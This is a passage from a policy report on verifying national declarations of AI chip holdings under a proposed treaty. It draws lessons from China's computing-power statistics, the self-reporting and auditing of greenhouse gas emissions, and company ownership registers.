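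Euratom is a weaker precedent on legal powers. Its founders gave it authority over civil nuclear material and made it the formal owner of enriched uranium and plutonium. The Commission has no comparable authority over AI chips. The 2024 regulation gives it a database but no inspectors, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Euratom's safeguards also exclude material in military use. Each government would probably insist on dealing with its military clusters itself, whatever the EU declared.

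If only some member states joined, a Union declaration would include chips in countries that had accepted no limits, and companies could move chips to those countries without going through customs. The participating states would have to record chips leaving for their neighbours, which is the kind of border record that the single market removed.

The Commission and the member states could divide the work as they do under a nuclear protocol in force since 2004. It assigns some reporting duties to the Commission and others to the states, and a state may hand its share to the Commission. For AI chips, national authorities could find the clusters, compel owners to report and handle military holdings. They would all use one form. The Commission would match serial numbers across borders, then send the combined register, still divided by country, to the treaty body. A small state without the staff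 to run its own register could let the Commission do it. This would need new EU legislation, because the member states adopted the present reporting duty to save energy.

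## China's computing-power statistics and plans

Chinese officials have already asked companies how many AI chips they have, which the European form does not ask. They also publish national totals for computing power several times a year. In *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, 周 and 赵 (2026) report that China had 2,592 exaFLOP/s of "intelligent" computing power at the end of September 2026, 146 per cent more than a year earlier. One exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second.

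The total came from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees telecoms and data centres. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) divides computing power into general (ordinary servers), intelligent (AI chips) and supercomputing, and adds the three together. It equates 1 exaFLOP/s with about 500,000 mainstream server processors, but does not say which number format to use.

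### How officials collect the figures

Operators supply some of the data. In January 2025, Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission, 上海市经济信息化委 (2025), passed on an MIIT order to register every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks on the ministry's China Computing Power Platform. A standard rack draws 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts, which is half the European threshold and enough for about 190 H100s. Companies had one week from the date of the notice to register.

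That spring, MIIT, the state planning commission and the National Data Administration, which coordinates data policy, ordered a nationwide survey of computing power. The Shanghai commission's notice, *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (上海市经济信息化委, 2025), required companies to describe their facilities as they stood at midnight on 31 March 2025, including the number of chips, the share made in China, total computing power and how full the racks were. Companies also had to report sites planned or under construction.

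This was close to a census of general and intelligent computing, though the notice did not cover supercomputers. Companies had only five days to deliver two stamped paper copies and a USB stick, and normally could not change their answers afterwards. The commission promised to trace bad data to whoever supplied it. The prospect of being traced may deter careless answers, but companies that later found honest mistakes had little reason to report them.

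The National Data Administration publishes its own totals. *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) reports 2,450 exaFLOP/s of intelligent computing power at the end of July 2026, in 16-bit format. A national monitoring platform covered 1,450 exaFLOP/s (59 per cent), so officials must have learned about the other 1,000, equal to about a million H100s, in some other way. MIIT is building a separate automated system and plans to extend it to the whole country, according to *《駐京專電》工信部：正開展算電協同政策研究和標準制定* (黃, 2026).

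Local platforms also collect data on computing power. 上海市数据局 (2026), Shanghai's data bureau, invited companies to offer computing power to local customers through the city's platform, provided they reported its type and size. Companies have a good reason to join if they are looking for customers, but not if they use all their chips to train their own models.

MIIT's research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), works from sales instead. In 中国信通院's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025), the institute estimates general and intelligent computing power with the same formula:

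computing power = sum over the last six years of (servers shipped that year × average speed of that year's servers).

CAICT's estimate, including supercomputers, was 435 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2023. MIIT's total for data centres and other infrastructure was 230, although both figures were for 32-bit numbers. Missing servers are unlikely to explain the gap, because the National Data Administration counted over 25 million servers in data centres, while CAICT's estimate used about 23 million. If those 25 million had the average speed CAICT assumed for ordinary servers, they would supply about 160 of MIIT's 230 exaFLOP/s. That would leave 70 for AI chips and supercomputers, compared with 294 in CAICT's estimate. MIIT had probably missed many AI chips or assigned them much lower speeds.

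### From exaFLOP/s to chips

An H100 is about fifteen times slower with ordinary 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, at 67 trillion operations per second, because its fastest circuits are designed for the simpler arithmetic of AI. One exaFLOP/s is therefore

10¹⁸ ÷ (6.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 15,000 H100s at 32 bits, or

10¹⁸ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1,000 H100s at 16 bits.

The chip score in the draft treaty on superintelligence cannot be used to correct for this, because an H100's score falls from 15,824 at 16 bits to 2,144 at 32 bits.

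The September 2026 announcement did not specify a number format. At 32 bits, 2,592 exaFLOP/s would equal the capacity of about 39 million H100s, nearly twice the number of leading AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. At 16 bits, it would equal that of 2.6 million, which is much more plausible. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) also gives the ministry's June total in 16-bit format.

| Date | Agency | Intelligent computing power (exaFLOP/s) | Format given | H100-equivalents, if 16-bit |
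|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | MIIT | 788 | None | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | 16-bit | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | MIIT | 1,882 | 16-bit | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | MIIT | 2,185 | 16-bit | 2.2 million |
| July 2026 | National Data Administration | 2,450 | 16-bit | 2.5 million |
| September 2026 | MIIT | 2,592 | None | 2.6 million |

MIIT and the National Data Administration may not count exactly the same things. If MIIT's total grew steadily between June and September, it would have been about 2,320 exaFLOP/s at the end of July. The National Data Administration's figure is about 130 exaFLOP/s higher, equivalent to about 130,000 H100s.

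A much larger discrepancy appeared in 2025. MIIT put intelligent computing power at 90 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2024, but 环球网's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025) reports 788 exaFLOP/s six months later. The ministry seems to have switched from measuring 32-bit performance to measuring 16-bit performance. Its 2023 total was for 32-bit numbers, and the 177 per cent growth it announced for the year to June 2026 is correct only if the 788 is comparable with the later 16-bit total. New construction and centres discovered in the stock-take may also have contributed to the increase. Outsiders cannot tell how much each factor added unless the old figures are recalculated in the new format.

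The change also makes MIIT's figure misleadingly close to CAICT's. CAICT estimated 782 exaFLOP/s of intelligent computing power for June 2025, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】信通院：截至去年6月中國計算設備算力總規模佔全球約兩成* (2026), which is within 1 per cent of MIIT's 788. But CAICT had converted its earlier estimates to 32 bits. If it did so again by halving the 16-bit speeds, its estimate is about twice the ministry's at the same precision, much like the gap in 2023.

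Shenzhen's plan for 2024–2025, *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, avoids this confusion by giving a number format for each target: 14 exaFLOP/s of general computing at 32 bits, 25 exaFLOP/s of intelligent computing at 16 bits and 2 exaFLOP/s of supercomputing at 64 bits. A declaration should also give the format of each figure, and should not add figures in different formats together.

### Targets and hubs

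The 2023 action plan aimed for more than 300 exaFLOP/s of computing power nationwide by 2025, with intelligent computing making up 35 per cent. This was a modest target, because China already had 197 exaFLOP/s in August 2023, according to Xinhua's *China unveils action plan for computing power infrastructure development* (2023). The total reached 230 at the end of 2023 and 280 at the end of 2024, above the interim targets of 220 and 260. Intelligent computing made up about 32 per cent of the total by the end of 2024, slightly ahead of schedule.

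China almost certainly passed 300 exaFLOP/s in 2025, although the change of format complicates the comparison. If capacity did not shrink, the rise from 90 to 788 suggests that one old unit equals at most 8.8 new ones. On that basis, the 1,590 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2025 equals at least 180 in the old format. Adding the 190 of general and supercomputing capacity from the end of 2024 gives at least 370. CAICT's estimate for June 2025 gives a more recent general figure of 180 exaFLOP/s, after subtracting intelligent computing from its total of 962.

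The government also plans where data centres should go. Under "East Data, West Computing", a policy launched in 2021, it designated eight national computing hubs. Four are in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, where they can process data from the crowded east. The others are around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu–Chongqing.

A national plan for greener data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, called for the hub regions to receive at least 60 per cent of new computing power by the end of 2025. By July 2026, the hubs and three newer zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply held over 85 per cent of all intelligent computing power. Half the hubs serve large population centres, so this figure does not measure how much computing power has moved west. It would still help a national authority decide where to send its inspectors first.

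Since 2025 the emphasis has shifted towards connecting data centres. The analysts 文 and 王 (2025) report in *算力风暴* that a new action plan aims to create a "computing internet" on which users can find and rent computing power in real time. To sell their capacity, companies would need to describe it in a common way, which could give officials better data without another questionnaire. MIIT also plans standards for assessing computing services, which it could use to specify the number format.

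### What the totals leave out

Private companies own so much of China's computing power that a useful total must include them. Internet companies bought 170 billion of the 253 billion yuan of AI servers sold in 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *靠智能算力趕超！報告稱大陸算力規模位世界第二 全球佔比兩成* (2026). The Shanghai stock-take included cloud companies and telecom operators, so at least some of the largest private owners had to respond. But a company with a small server room could fall below the ministry's registration threshold of 100 racks.

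Military computing capacity is harder to account for. Shanghai addressed its notice to telecom, data-centre and cloud companies, and there is no sign that military units had to reply. A shipment estimate might include servers sold to the military, but it would not show where they went.

Scher and colleagues estimated that between 100,000 and one million H100s had been smuggled, which is equivalent to between 4 and 38 per cent of the September 2026 total. Companies had to report both their total and the domestic share, so a truthful answer to the stock-take would have included these chips. The government forbade anyone to leak or sell the answers, but an owner of smuggled chips might still have feared exposing its supplier to American investigators. CAICT's method would miss any smuggled servers that do not appear in the sales data.

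CAICT's estimates also omit Hong Kong and Macau. Its earlier *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* omitted them too, along with Taiwan. A Chinese declaration would need to include any chips in Hong Kong and Macau.

Computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad should normally appear in the host country's declaration. The Shanghai stock-take followed this principle by covering only facilities in the city. But the 2023 action plan encourages Chinese companies to build data centres overseas, so a total limited to Chinese territory would increasingly understate the computing power those companies can use.

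### Reasons to exaggerate

Local officials have several reasons to report large numbers. One is a national index, supported by MIIT, that ranks computing capabilities. The Jiangsu Provincial Government announced in *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) that the province ranked second, with 65.51 exaFLOP/s of intelligent computing power at the end of 2025. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, claims about 120 exaFLOP/s, according to 廉 (2026). Hohhot may have nearly twice as much computing power as Jiangsu, or its figure may be higher because it uses a less precise number format or counts planned capacity.

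Guangzhou has offered up to 10 million yuan for qualifying projects in industrial parks that add more than 2 exaFLOP/s of computing power. Reaching that threshold takes about 2,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, but only about 1,000 at 8-bit. Unless the city specifies the precision, a developer can double a project's reported capacity by using the 8-bit figure.

Local governments also own investment companies that build computing centres. 文 and 王 explain that these companies want to help the regional economy and find new business for themselves, so they may build before they have enough customers. CAICT (中国信通院) acknowledges in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) that use varies widely between AI computing centres, and that those led by local governments or state investors especially need to become more useful. CAICT is the ministry's own institute, so this is good evidence that some centres are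 underused.

Officials may have counted the chips correctly even if centres are idle. MIIT's reported occupancy of 71.4 per cent in June 2026 does not settle whether they did, because it measures how full the racks are, not how heavily the chips are used.

Some rules also give officials and operators a reason to misreport. Under the greener data-centre plan, a city using less than half its rack space should generally not plan large new data centres, so its officials have a reason to report empty racks as full. In Shanghai, 上海市经济信息化委 (2026) included computing facilities of more than 800 racks in its energy inspections, so an operator with 810 racks might prefer to report 790.

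These incentives are not evidence of fraud, though China has had to revise other official statistics, including those for coal. Inspectors could test the computing figures by checking a sample of statistical returns against invoices and the physical chips. They should start with government-backed centres that received subsidies, since their owners had the most to gain from reporting high capacity.

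### Outside estimates

The best-known outside estimates come from the market-research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur, which put China's intelligent computing power at 725.3 exaFLOP/s in 2024 and expected 1,037.3 in 2025 (谷, 2025). Their forecast for 2026 is 2,576.5 exaFLOP/s, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. The 87.9% growth rate implies a revised 2025 figure of about 1,370, compared with the government's 1,590.

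A difference of 16 per cent is fairly small for a fast-growing industry. But the estimates may not be fully independent, because CAICT also uses IDC data and Inspur sells more AI servers in China than any other company. If both estimates rely on the same sales records, they could omit the same smuggled chips.

Spending provides another rough check on the official growth. The 253 billion yuan (about $35 billion) spent on AI servers in 2025 would buy about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the draft treaty's price of roughly $31,000 per H100. The increase from IDC's 2024 estimate to the official 2025 total was about 865 exaFLOP/s, or 870,000 H100-equivalents. Chip prices in China differ from the treaty's figure, and many servers contain weaker chips, so the comparison shows only that the official growth is plausible.

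Supercomputer rankings are much less useful. *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍* (陳) relays a South China Morning Post report that China's March 2026 total was more than 6,000 times its computing power on the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Some experts suspected hidden computing power, but the computer scientist Jack Dongarra pointed out that China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines and that AI computing speeds are usually higher than general computing speeds. TOP500 also ranks individual supercomputers by a 64-bit test, so it would leave out most commercial AI data centres even if every country took part.

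### Is Beijing ahead of Washington?

China is administratively better prepared than the United States to declare its computing capacity. Its officials have a registration system with a low threshold, have asked for chip numbers, and can send the same questions through every provincial government. The nearest American equivalents are a one-off survey of AI developers and the EIA's proposed survey, which would start at 1 megawatt, four times the Chinese threshold.

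The Chinese government also appears to track the largest clusters. 人民網日本語版's *中国のAI演算能力規模が世界2位に 報告書* (2026) reports 42 clusters with 10,000 AI chips at the end of 2025, and CGTN Japanese's *中国のAI向け計算能力が2185EFLOPSに到達 人型ロボットは世界の過半数に* (2026) reports 52 sites with more than 10,000 chips by June 2026. Other governments would most want a declaration to cover these sites.

The advantage is smaller than the frequent announcements suggest. In July 2026 the national platform monitored only 59 per cent of the computing power the government said it had, and the response rate to the 2025 stock-take is not public. The United States may also find it easier to convince others that its figures are accurate, because many of its largest chip owners are listed companies that publish accounts, which independent researchers can compare with satellite images and sales. China would probably have to show inspectors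 the individual returns behind its total.

A treaty that limited computing power would also give officials who now gain from reporting large numbers a reason to report small ones. Any past exaggeration would then be hard to explain. If China announced 2.6 million H100-equivalents one year and declared 2 million the next, other governments would ask where the other 600,000 had gone. Those chips might never have existed, but to prove it, Chinese officials would have to admit publishing false statistics.

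## Accuracy of self-reported emissions

Officials who compile greenhouse gas inventories have long collected figures from companies, filled the gaps and sent a national total to a treaty body, as a compute registry would. The UN climate convention of 1992 requires developed countries to submit an inventory every year. Researchers have compared many of the underlying reports with independent measurements, which provides evidence of how often companies misreport and why.

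### From the factory to the UN

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects the company reports. According to EPA (2024), more than 8,000 facilities and suppliers must report each year, generally because they account for at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. In a few industries, such as cement, every plant must report.

The EPA uses the reports in 26 categories of its inventory, in different ways. For lime production it takes companies' emissions figures directly, while for industrial wastewater it uses them only to check its own estimate. It can't simply add the reports together to get total emissions, because they leave out farms, forests and most small emitters. They also cover both the companies that sell fuel and the large plants that burn it, so adding them would count much of the same carbon twice. Similarly, the registry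 would count the same chips three times if Alder, Birch and Cedar all reported them.

Two of the EPA's practices would suit a compute registry. A plant whose emissions fall below 25,000 tonnes must normally keep reporting until they have stayed below that level for five years, or below 15,000 tonnes for three, and must then explain the reduction. Under a similar rule, Birch could not drop out of the registry by selling half its chips to Cedar. When the EPA began using company reports in the inventory, it recalculated the figures back to 1990 so that the new data source would not look like a change in pollution. China's computing totals needed a similar recalculation when the number format changed.

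EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Report Verification* (2017) describes how the agency checks companies' emissions reports. The reporting software rejects a form with essential fields missing. After a company certifies and submits its report, other programs check for impossible values, such as more than 8,784 operating hours in a year, and for quarterly figures that don't add up to the annual one. They also compare each plant's report with reports from similar plants, the plant's own earlier reports and data submitted to other agencies. Staff review anything suspicious and contact the company.

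*Evaluation of Alternative Verification Approaches For Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule Subparts* (Grogan-McCulloch, 2013), a memo for the EPA, reports that the agency contacted about 2,360 of 6,700 facilities (35 per cent) about possible errors in the first year, and about 3,440 of 8,000 (43 per cent) in the second. Reporting had not necessarily got worse, because the agency had more than doubled its automatic checks and several industries were reporting for the first time. These percentages are not error rates, since some companies had a good explanation and a false but plausible figure would have passed the checks. They do indicate the workload, however. If the US energy-statistics agency surveyed 1,400 data centres and had to query the same share, it would have to contact 500 to 600 of them.

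### The United States stops reporting

The EPA did not publish its annual greenhouse gas inventory, due on 15 April 2025, the first time it had failed to do so in nearly 30 years, according to CBS News' *The EPA didn't release its annual U.S. greenhouse gas emissions report*. Its staff had already finished the inventory, and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, obtained it through a freedom-of-information request and posted it online. EDF's David Lyon (2026) writes in *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas* that Russia was the only other developed country to miss its obligation, and that the EPA appeared not to have started the 2026 inventory.

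President Trump announced on 7 January 2026 that the United States would leave the UN climate convention altogether, according to Down To Earth's *Damn the torpedoes! Trump ditches a crucial climate treaty*. OKDiario's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027* reports that the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027.

The company reports may end too. In September 2025 the EPA proposed abolishing them for 46 types of source, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). EPA head Lee Zeldin said this would save businesses up to $2.4 billion and that the reports had no material effect on health or the environment, according to CBS News' *Trump administration plans to end EPA's greenhouse gas tracking program*.

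The repeal is not yet final. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* reports that the EPA has twice postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions, first to October 2026 and then to 10 March 2027, 11 days after the United States leaves the convention. The agency said it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments and could not get its reporting software ready. The EPA has lost nearly a quarter of its workforce since January 2025. EDF and another environmental group have sued over the second delay.

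Some companies that report their emissions want the reporting to continue. Businesses told the EPA that the reports help them comply with foreign governments' rules and show customers that their products are low in carbon, according to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. Companies might also support a compute registry if, for example, a certificate of registration made it easier to buy more chips.

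In *EPA stopped tracking emissions. So this university stepped in*, Chemnick (2026) reports that the University of Maryland published a substitute inventory on 15 April 2026. The university estimated American emissions in 2024 at about 5,300 million tonnes. But it used the data and methods behind the EPA's earlier inventories, and it cannot require a refinery to report its emissions. If companies stop reporting, the university's estimates will probably become less reliable in the industries where the EPA relied most on company reports.

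State governments had also depended on the federal system. Maine delayed its emissions report because the EPA had not updated the data the state used, according to Bangor Daily News (2026). Colorado had to design its own reporting forms when the federal software was unavailable.

Outsiders can still estimate the American total because most emissions come from burning fuel, and other official statistics record how much fuel a country uses. The UN Environment Programme calculated that US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). If a country stopped declaring its AI chips, researchers could similarly estimate from sales how many it had, but not where they were.

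### Wrong formulas and missing sources

Companies calculate most of their emissions instead of measuring them. A gas company might count its valves and multiply by an average leak rate. Its report may be wrong because the leak rate is wrong, because the company overlooked a leaking tank, or because it lied about the valves. Officials need to know which, because each problem calls for a different remedy.

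| Cause | In an emissions report | In a chip report | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | The company counts its valves correctly but uses too low a leak rate | Officials convert an operator's megawatts into too many chips | Measure a sample of sites and correct the formula for everyone |
| Missing source | Nobody reports a faulty tank | A firm unknown to officials reports nothing | Search without relying on the companies' own lists |
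| Lying | A power company fakes a coal test | An owner leaves 2,000 chips off its list | Independent checks, and penalties larger than the gain |

Official figures for methane from American oil and gas show the first two errors. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) estimated that the industry released 13 million tonnes in 2015, about 60 per cent more than the EPA's inventory showed. The paper scaled up measurements from individual facilities to the whole country and compared the results with aircraft readings. It concluded that the official methods probably missed gas released when equipment malfunctioned.

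*US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) covers six regions. On average, 2.95 per cent of the gas produced in those regions escaped, roughly three times the rate implied by the national inventory. In 11 of the 15 surveys, fewer than 1.7 per cent of well sites produced at least half of the well-site emissions. A company that inspected 20 typical wells and multiplied the result by its number of wells could easily have missed all of these high-emitting sites.

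These studies do not show that companies lied. Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production emissions inventories*, rebuilt the production estimate from measurements of individual pieces of equipment. Their total agreed with the field studies, and they traced most of its difference from the official estimate to storage tanks and equipment leaks, whose emissions the official method underestimated. Fining a company for using the approved leak rate would not have corrected that error. In 2024 the EPA changed the method to allow more use of measurements and to require companies to report large accidental releases separately. Its 2025 proposal would delay reporting until 2034 for the oil and gas companies still required to report.

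EPA says many reporters can also choose between several approved methods and change them from year to year. A plant's reported emissions might therefore fall without any change in its actual emissions. Similarly, a data centre might seem to lose chips if its operator reported maximum building load one year and installed power the next.

China's main omission was coal. The national statistics agency revised its figures in 2015, after an economic census found gaps in the data, especially from small companies and factories. The new figures showed that the country had burned up to 17 per cent more coal in some years than officials had reported. According to The New York Times' *China Burns Much More Coal Than Reported* (2015), the increase for 2012 was about 600 million tonnes, or more than 70 per cent of America's annual coal use.

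Regular surveys had missed this coal for over a decade. Officials found it by going out to look for businesses, and could not have found it by checking existing reports more carefully. A compute registry would also have to search for businesses from time to time.

Outside estimates of China's emissions had a formula error in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production in China*, tested samples of Chinese coal and found that each tonne released about 40 per cent less carbon than the standard international values implied. They also estimated that China had used 10 per cent more energy between 2000 and 2012 than its statistics showed. After making both corrections and lowering the figure for cement, they put China's 2013 emissions 14 per cent below earlier estimates. Two large errors can offset each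 other and leave a total nearly right. If a registry missed some chips but overstated the speed of the rest, its total could look accurate until officials corrected one of the mistakes.

### False reports

China's national carbon market, which opened in 2021, gave power companies a financial reason to underreport their emissions. They needed permits for these emissions, which they calculated partly from the carbon content of their coal. A company without a laboratory test had to use a deliberately high default value, so a test showing less carbon saved it money.

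Suppose a plant's emissions, calculated with the default value, are 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A fake test showing 10 per cent less carbon would save it 500,000 permits, worth 25 million yuan at 50 yuan each, while the maximum fine for a false report was 30,000 yuan.

In March 2022 China's environment ministry named four consulting, testing and verification firms that it accused of helping to corrupt the data, including by altering laboratory reports and making up coal samples. The ministry also lowered the default value by about 8 per cent, which reduced the gain from a fake test. Regulations in force since May 2024 allow fines of five to ten times the illegal profit.

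Provincial governments, rather than the power companies, were responsible for hiring the verifiers in this market. This did not prevent the fraud, because a verifier who only checks the arithmetic on a forged laboratory report will find nothing wrong. An auditor of AI chips who looked only at the owner's invoices could make the same mistake.

Officials can look for signs of lying without site visits. America's Toxics Release Inventory requires plants to report releases of more than 600 chemicals and chemical categories. According to Grogan-McCulloch, plants may estimate the amounts from the best information they have, and they certify the accuracy of their own reports. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air-pollution reports with readings from government monitors. For some chemicals, the readings did not confirm the large reductions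 that companies had reported.

De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the reported amounts. In many natural collections of numbers that span a wide range, the share beginning with the digit *d* is

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*).

Benford's law predicts that in many data sets about 30 per cent of the numbers should start with 1, and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. Emissions reports for lead and nitric acid, which regulators control strictly, did not follow this pattern where the researchers expected them to. This suggests inaccurate reporting but doesn't prove fraud, since honest engineers who round their estimates can also distort the pattern. It also doesn't identify the plants responsible.

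Checking the first digits of reported AI chip counts would be a poor test of their accuracy, because companies often buy chips in servers of eight and install them in halls of standard sizes. Officials would learn more by looking for an unusual number of sites just below the reporting threshold.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on outside auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where polluting plants had to hire private firms to measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a reform of this system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new arrangement, while the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

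For the plants in the new arrangement, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers returned to some of the plants without warning the auditors and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

The old system produced mostly worthless reports. For soot and dust, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the independent measurements found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors.

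The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, presumably because they now expected the regulator to find out. Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, they could not tell how much each contributed. A government that adopted only central payment might get a much smaller improvement.

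Sending more inspectors had less effect. In a second experiment in Gujarat, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and had the regulator choose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's staff already had a good idea of which plants were worst, and random visits found fewer serious violations than visits the staff chose. A compute registry could use random checks to estimate its overall error rate and send other inspectors where electricity records or tip-offs suggest a problem.

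The European Union's carbon market still lets companies choose and pay their verifiers. Each year a plant calculates its emissions following a plan that regulators have approved, and an accredited verifier checks the data and normally visits the site. The verifier must be reasonably sure that the report contains no significant error, which usually means one above 5 per cent, or 2 per cent for plants that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. National accreditation bodies supervise the verifiers, and a lead auditor who has checked the same company five times must wait three years before checking it again. Companies that fail to hand over enough permits pay at least €100 for every missing tonne.

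These safeguards reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it, because a verification firm can send a different lead auditor and keep the client. The European Court of Auditors' report *The integrity and implementation of the EU ETS* (2015) found significant weaknesses in how member states checked reports and supervised the system. Companies responsible for over 99 per cent of emissions typically hand over the permits they owe, but the number owed is based on verified emissions, so that figure doesn't measure whether the verified emissions are correct. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurements at a random sample of European plants, as the researchers did in Gujarat, so the error rate of verified reports is unknown.

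Data from two Chinese trial carbon markets offer a partial substitute. *Integrity of firms' emissions reporting in China's early carbon markets* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared companies' own figures with those of their verifiers. In Beijing the average difference fell from 17 per cent in 2012 to 4 per cent in 2014 and 2015, probably because companies learned how to fill in the forms. In Hubei province it was 6 per cent in 2014 and 5 per cent in 2015. The comparison cannot reveal errors that a company and its verifier both made or both concealed.

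The EPA rejected outside verifiers for its own programme, and Grogan-McCulloch lists the reasons. Verification would have cost thousands of dollars for each of more than 8,000 reporters. The EPA would also have had to accredit the verifiers and check for conflicts of interest each time a company hired one. Verification would have taken three to six months, and the EPA would still have had to run its own checks, so it could not have published the data until eight to ten months after the reporting deadline. Inspecting every reporter itself would have been no easier, since 100 visits a year would have reached only 1.25 per cent of them.

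Cost is a weaker objection for AI chips, because far fewer companies own large clusters and the chips are so expensive. The delay matters more, because a state that must update its declaration every 90 days cannot wait six months for a verifier. It would have to declare unaudited figures first and correct them later.

### Chips can be counted, but they also move

An inspector cannot measure last year's emissions. But AI chips are separate objects with serial numbers, and two honest people who count the chips in the same data hall on the same day should get the same answer. If owners report the number and model of their chips, formula errors mostly disappear. Officials still need a formula to convert chip models into H100-equivalents, but they can correct a wrong conversion value once for every company, without asking anyone to report again.

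Unlike a power station, however, AI chips can be moved between audits. Suppose an auditor counts Birch's 5,000 H100s in Alder's hall on Monday. On Tuesday Birch moves 250 servers, containing 2,000 of those chips, to a second hall that already holds another 3,000. A different auditor counts 5,000 there on Thursday. Both counts are correct, but they add up to 10,000 when Birch owns only 8,000. If the auditors had recorded serial numbers, officials would notice that 2,000 of them appeared twice.

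Serial numbers would not help if Birch hid the 2,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse before the first auditor arrived. The auditor would count 3,000 chips and find a matching list. Officials could discover the shortage by comparing the owner's list with the manufacturer's sales, or by making the first visit unannounced. They could also ask Alder for its electricity readings, which would show a sudden drop.

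Repeat counts, which worked well in Gujarat, would have to follow within days of the first. If a second team returned after two months and found only 4,000 of the 5,000 chips reported, the first auditor might have lied or the owner might have sold 1,000. The 14 days' notice of transfers in the draft superintelligence treaty would help to tell these cases apart, because a lawful sale would already be on record.

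Even a small number of repeat counts can expose a bad auditor. Imagine an auditing firm that certifies 50 halls and falsifies 10 of the counts. If officials choose five halls at random and recount them, the chance that they pick at least one of the ten is

1 − (40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48 × 37/47 × 36/46) ≈ 69 per cent.

With ten recounts it is about 92 per cent. This assumes the recounts are honest, so the registry should choose and pay the people who do them.

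Europe's tolerance for small errors in emissions reports would be a mistake in a chip count. Two per cent of a company's 100,000 H100s is 2,000 chips, 125 times the size of the smallest cluster that the draft treaty would control. Some chips fail and go back to the manufacturer, so an auditor can reasonably accept a few missing from a hall but should ask for the return papers.

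## Accuracy of company ownership registers

Officials who know how many chips are in every data hall may still not know who controls them, because a company can divide its chips among subsidiaries with unrelated names. To find out, officials need to trace each subsidiary to its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Governments have built registers of beneficial owners to fight money laundering. Britain has published its register since 2016, so outsiders have been able to check it for mistakes.

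Suppose a compute registry requires a report from any company with more than 1,000 H100s. Birch, the chip owner in the earlier examples, sets up ten subsidiaries and gives each of them 900. None has to report, although Birch controls 9,000 chips. The law could apply the threshold to the combined chips of all companies under common control, but officials could enforce this only if they knew who controlled each company.

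Officials would mainly need to know who controls a company, which is not always the person who profits from it. Finance Uncovered's *There is a serious loophole in the 'beneficial owner' register* criticises the British register for mostly recording who controls companies. That matters less for AI chips, since a pension fund that receives 30 per cent of Birch's profits may have no say in who uses the chips. Even a perfect ownership register would lead officials only to whoever controls Birch, not to Cedar, the customer that rents the chips.

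Joint ventures are harder to assign. Open Ownership's *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* notes that British companies report stakes only in broad bands, the lowest being 25 to 50 per cent. If three firms hold 40, 30 and 30 per cent of a company with 10,000 chips, all three fall in the same band. If each reported the chips as its own, the total would be 30,000. A compute registry should ask for exact percentages and list a jointly controlled cluster once, under the names of all its controllers.

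### Britain's unchecked register

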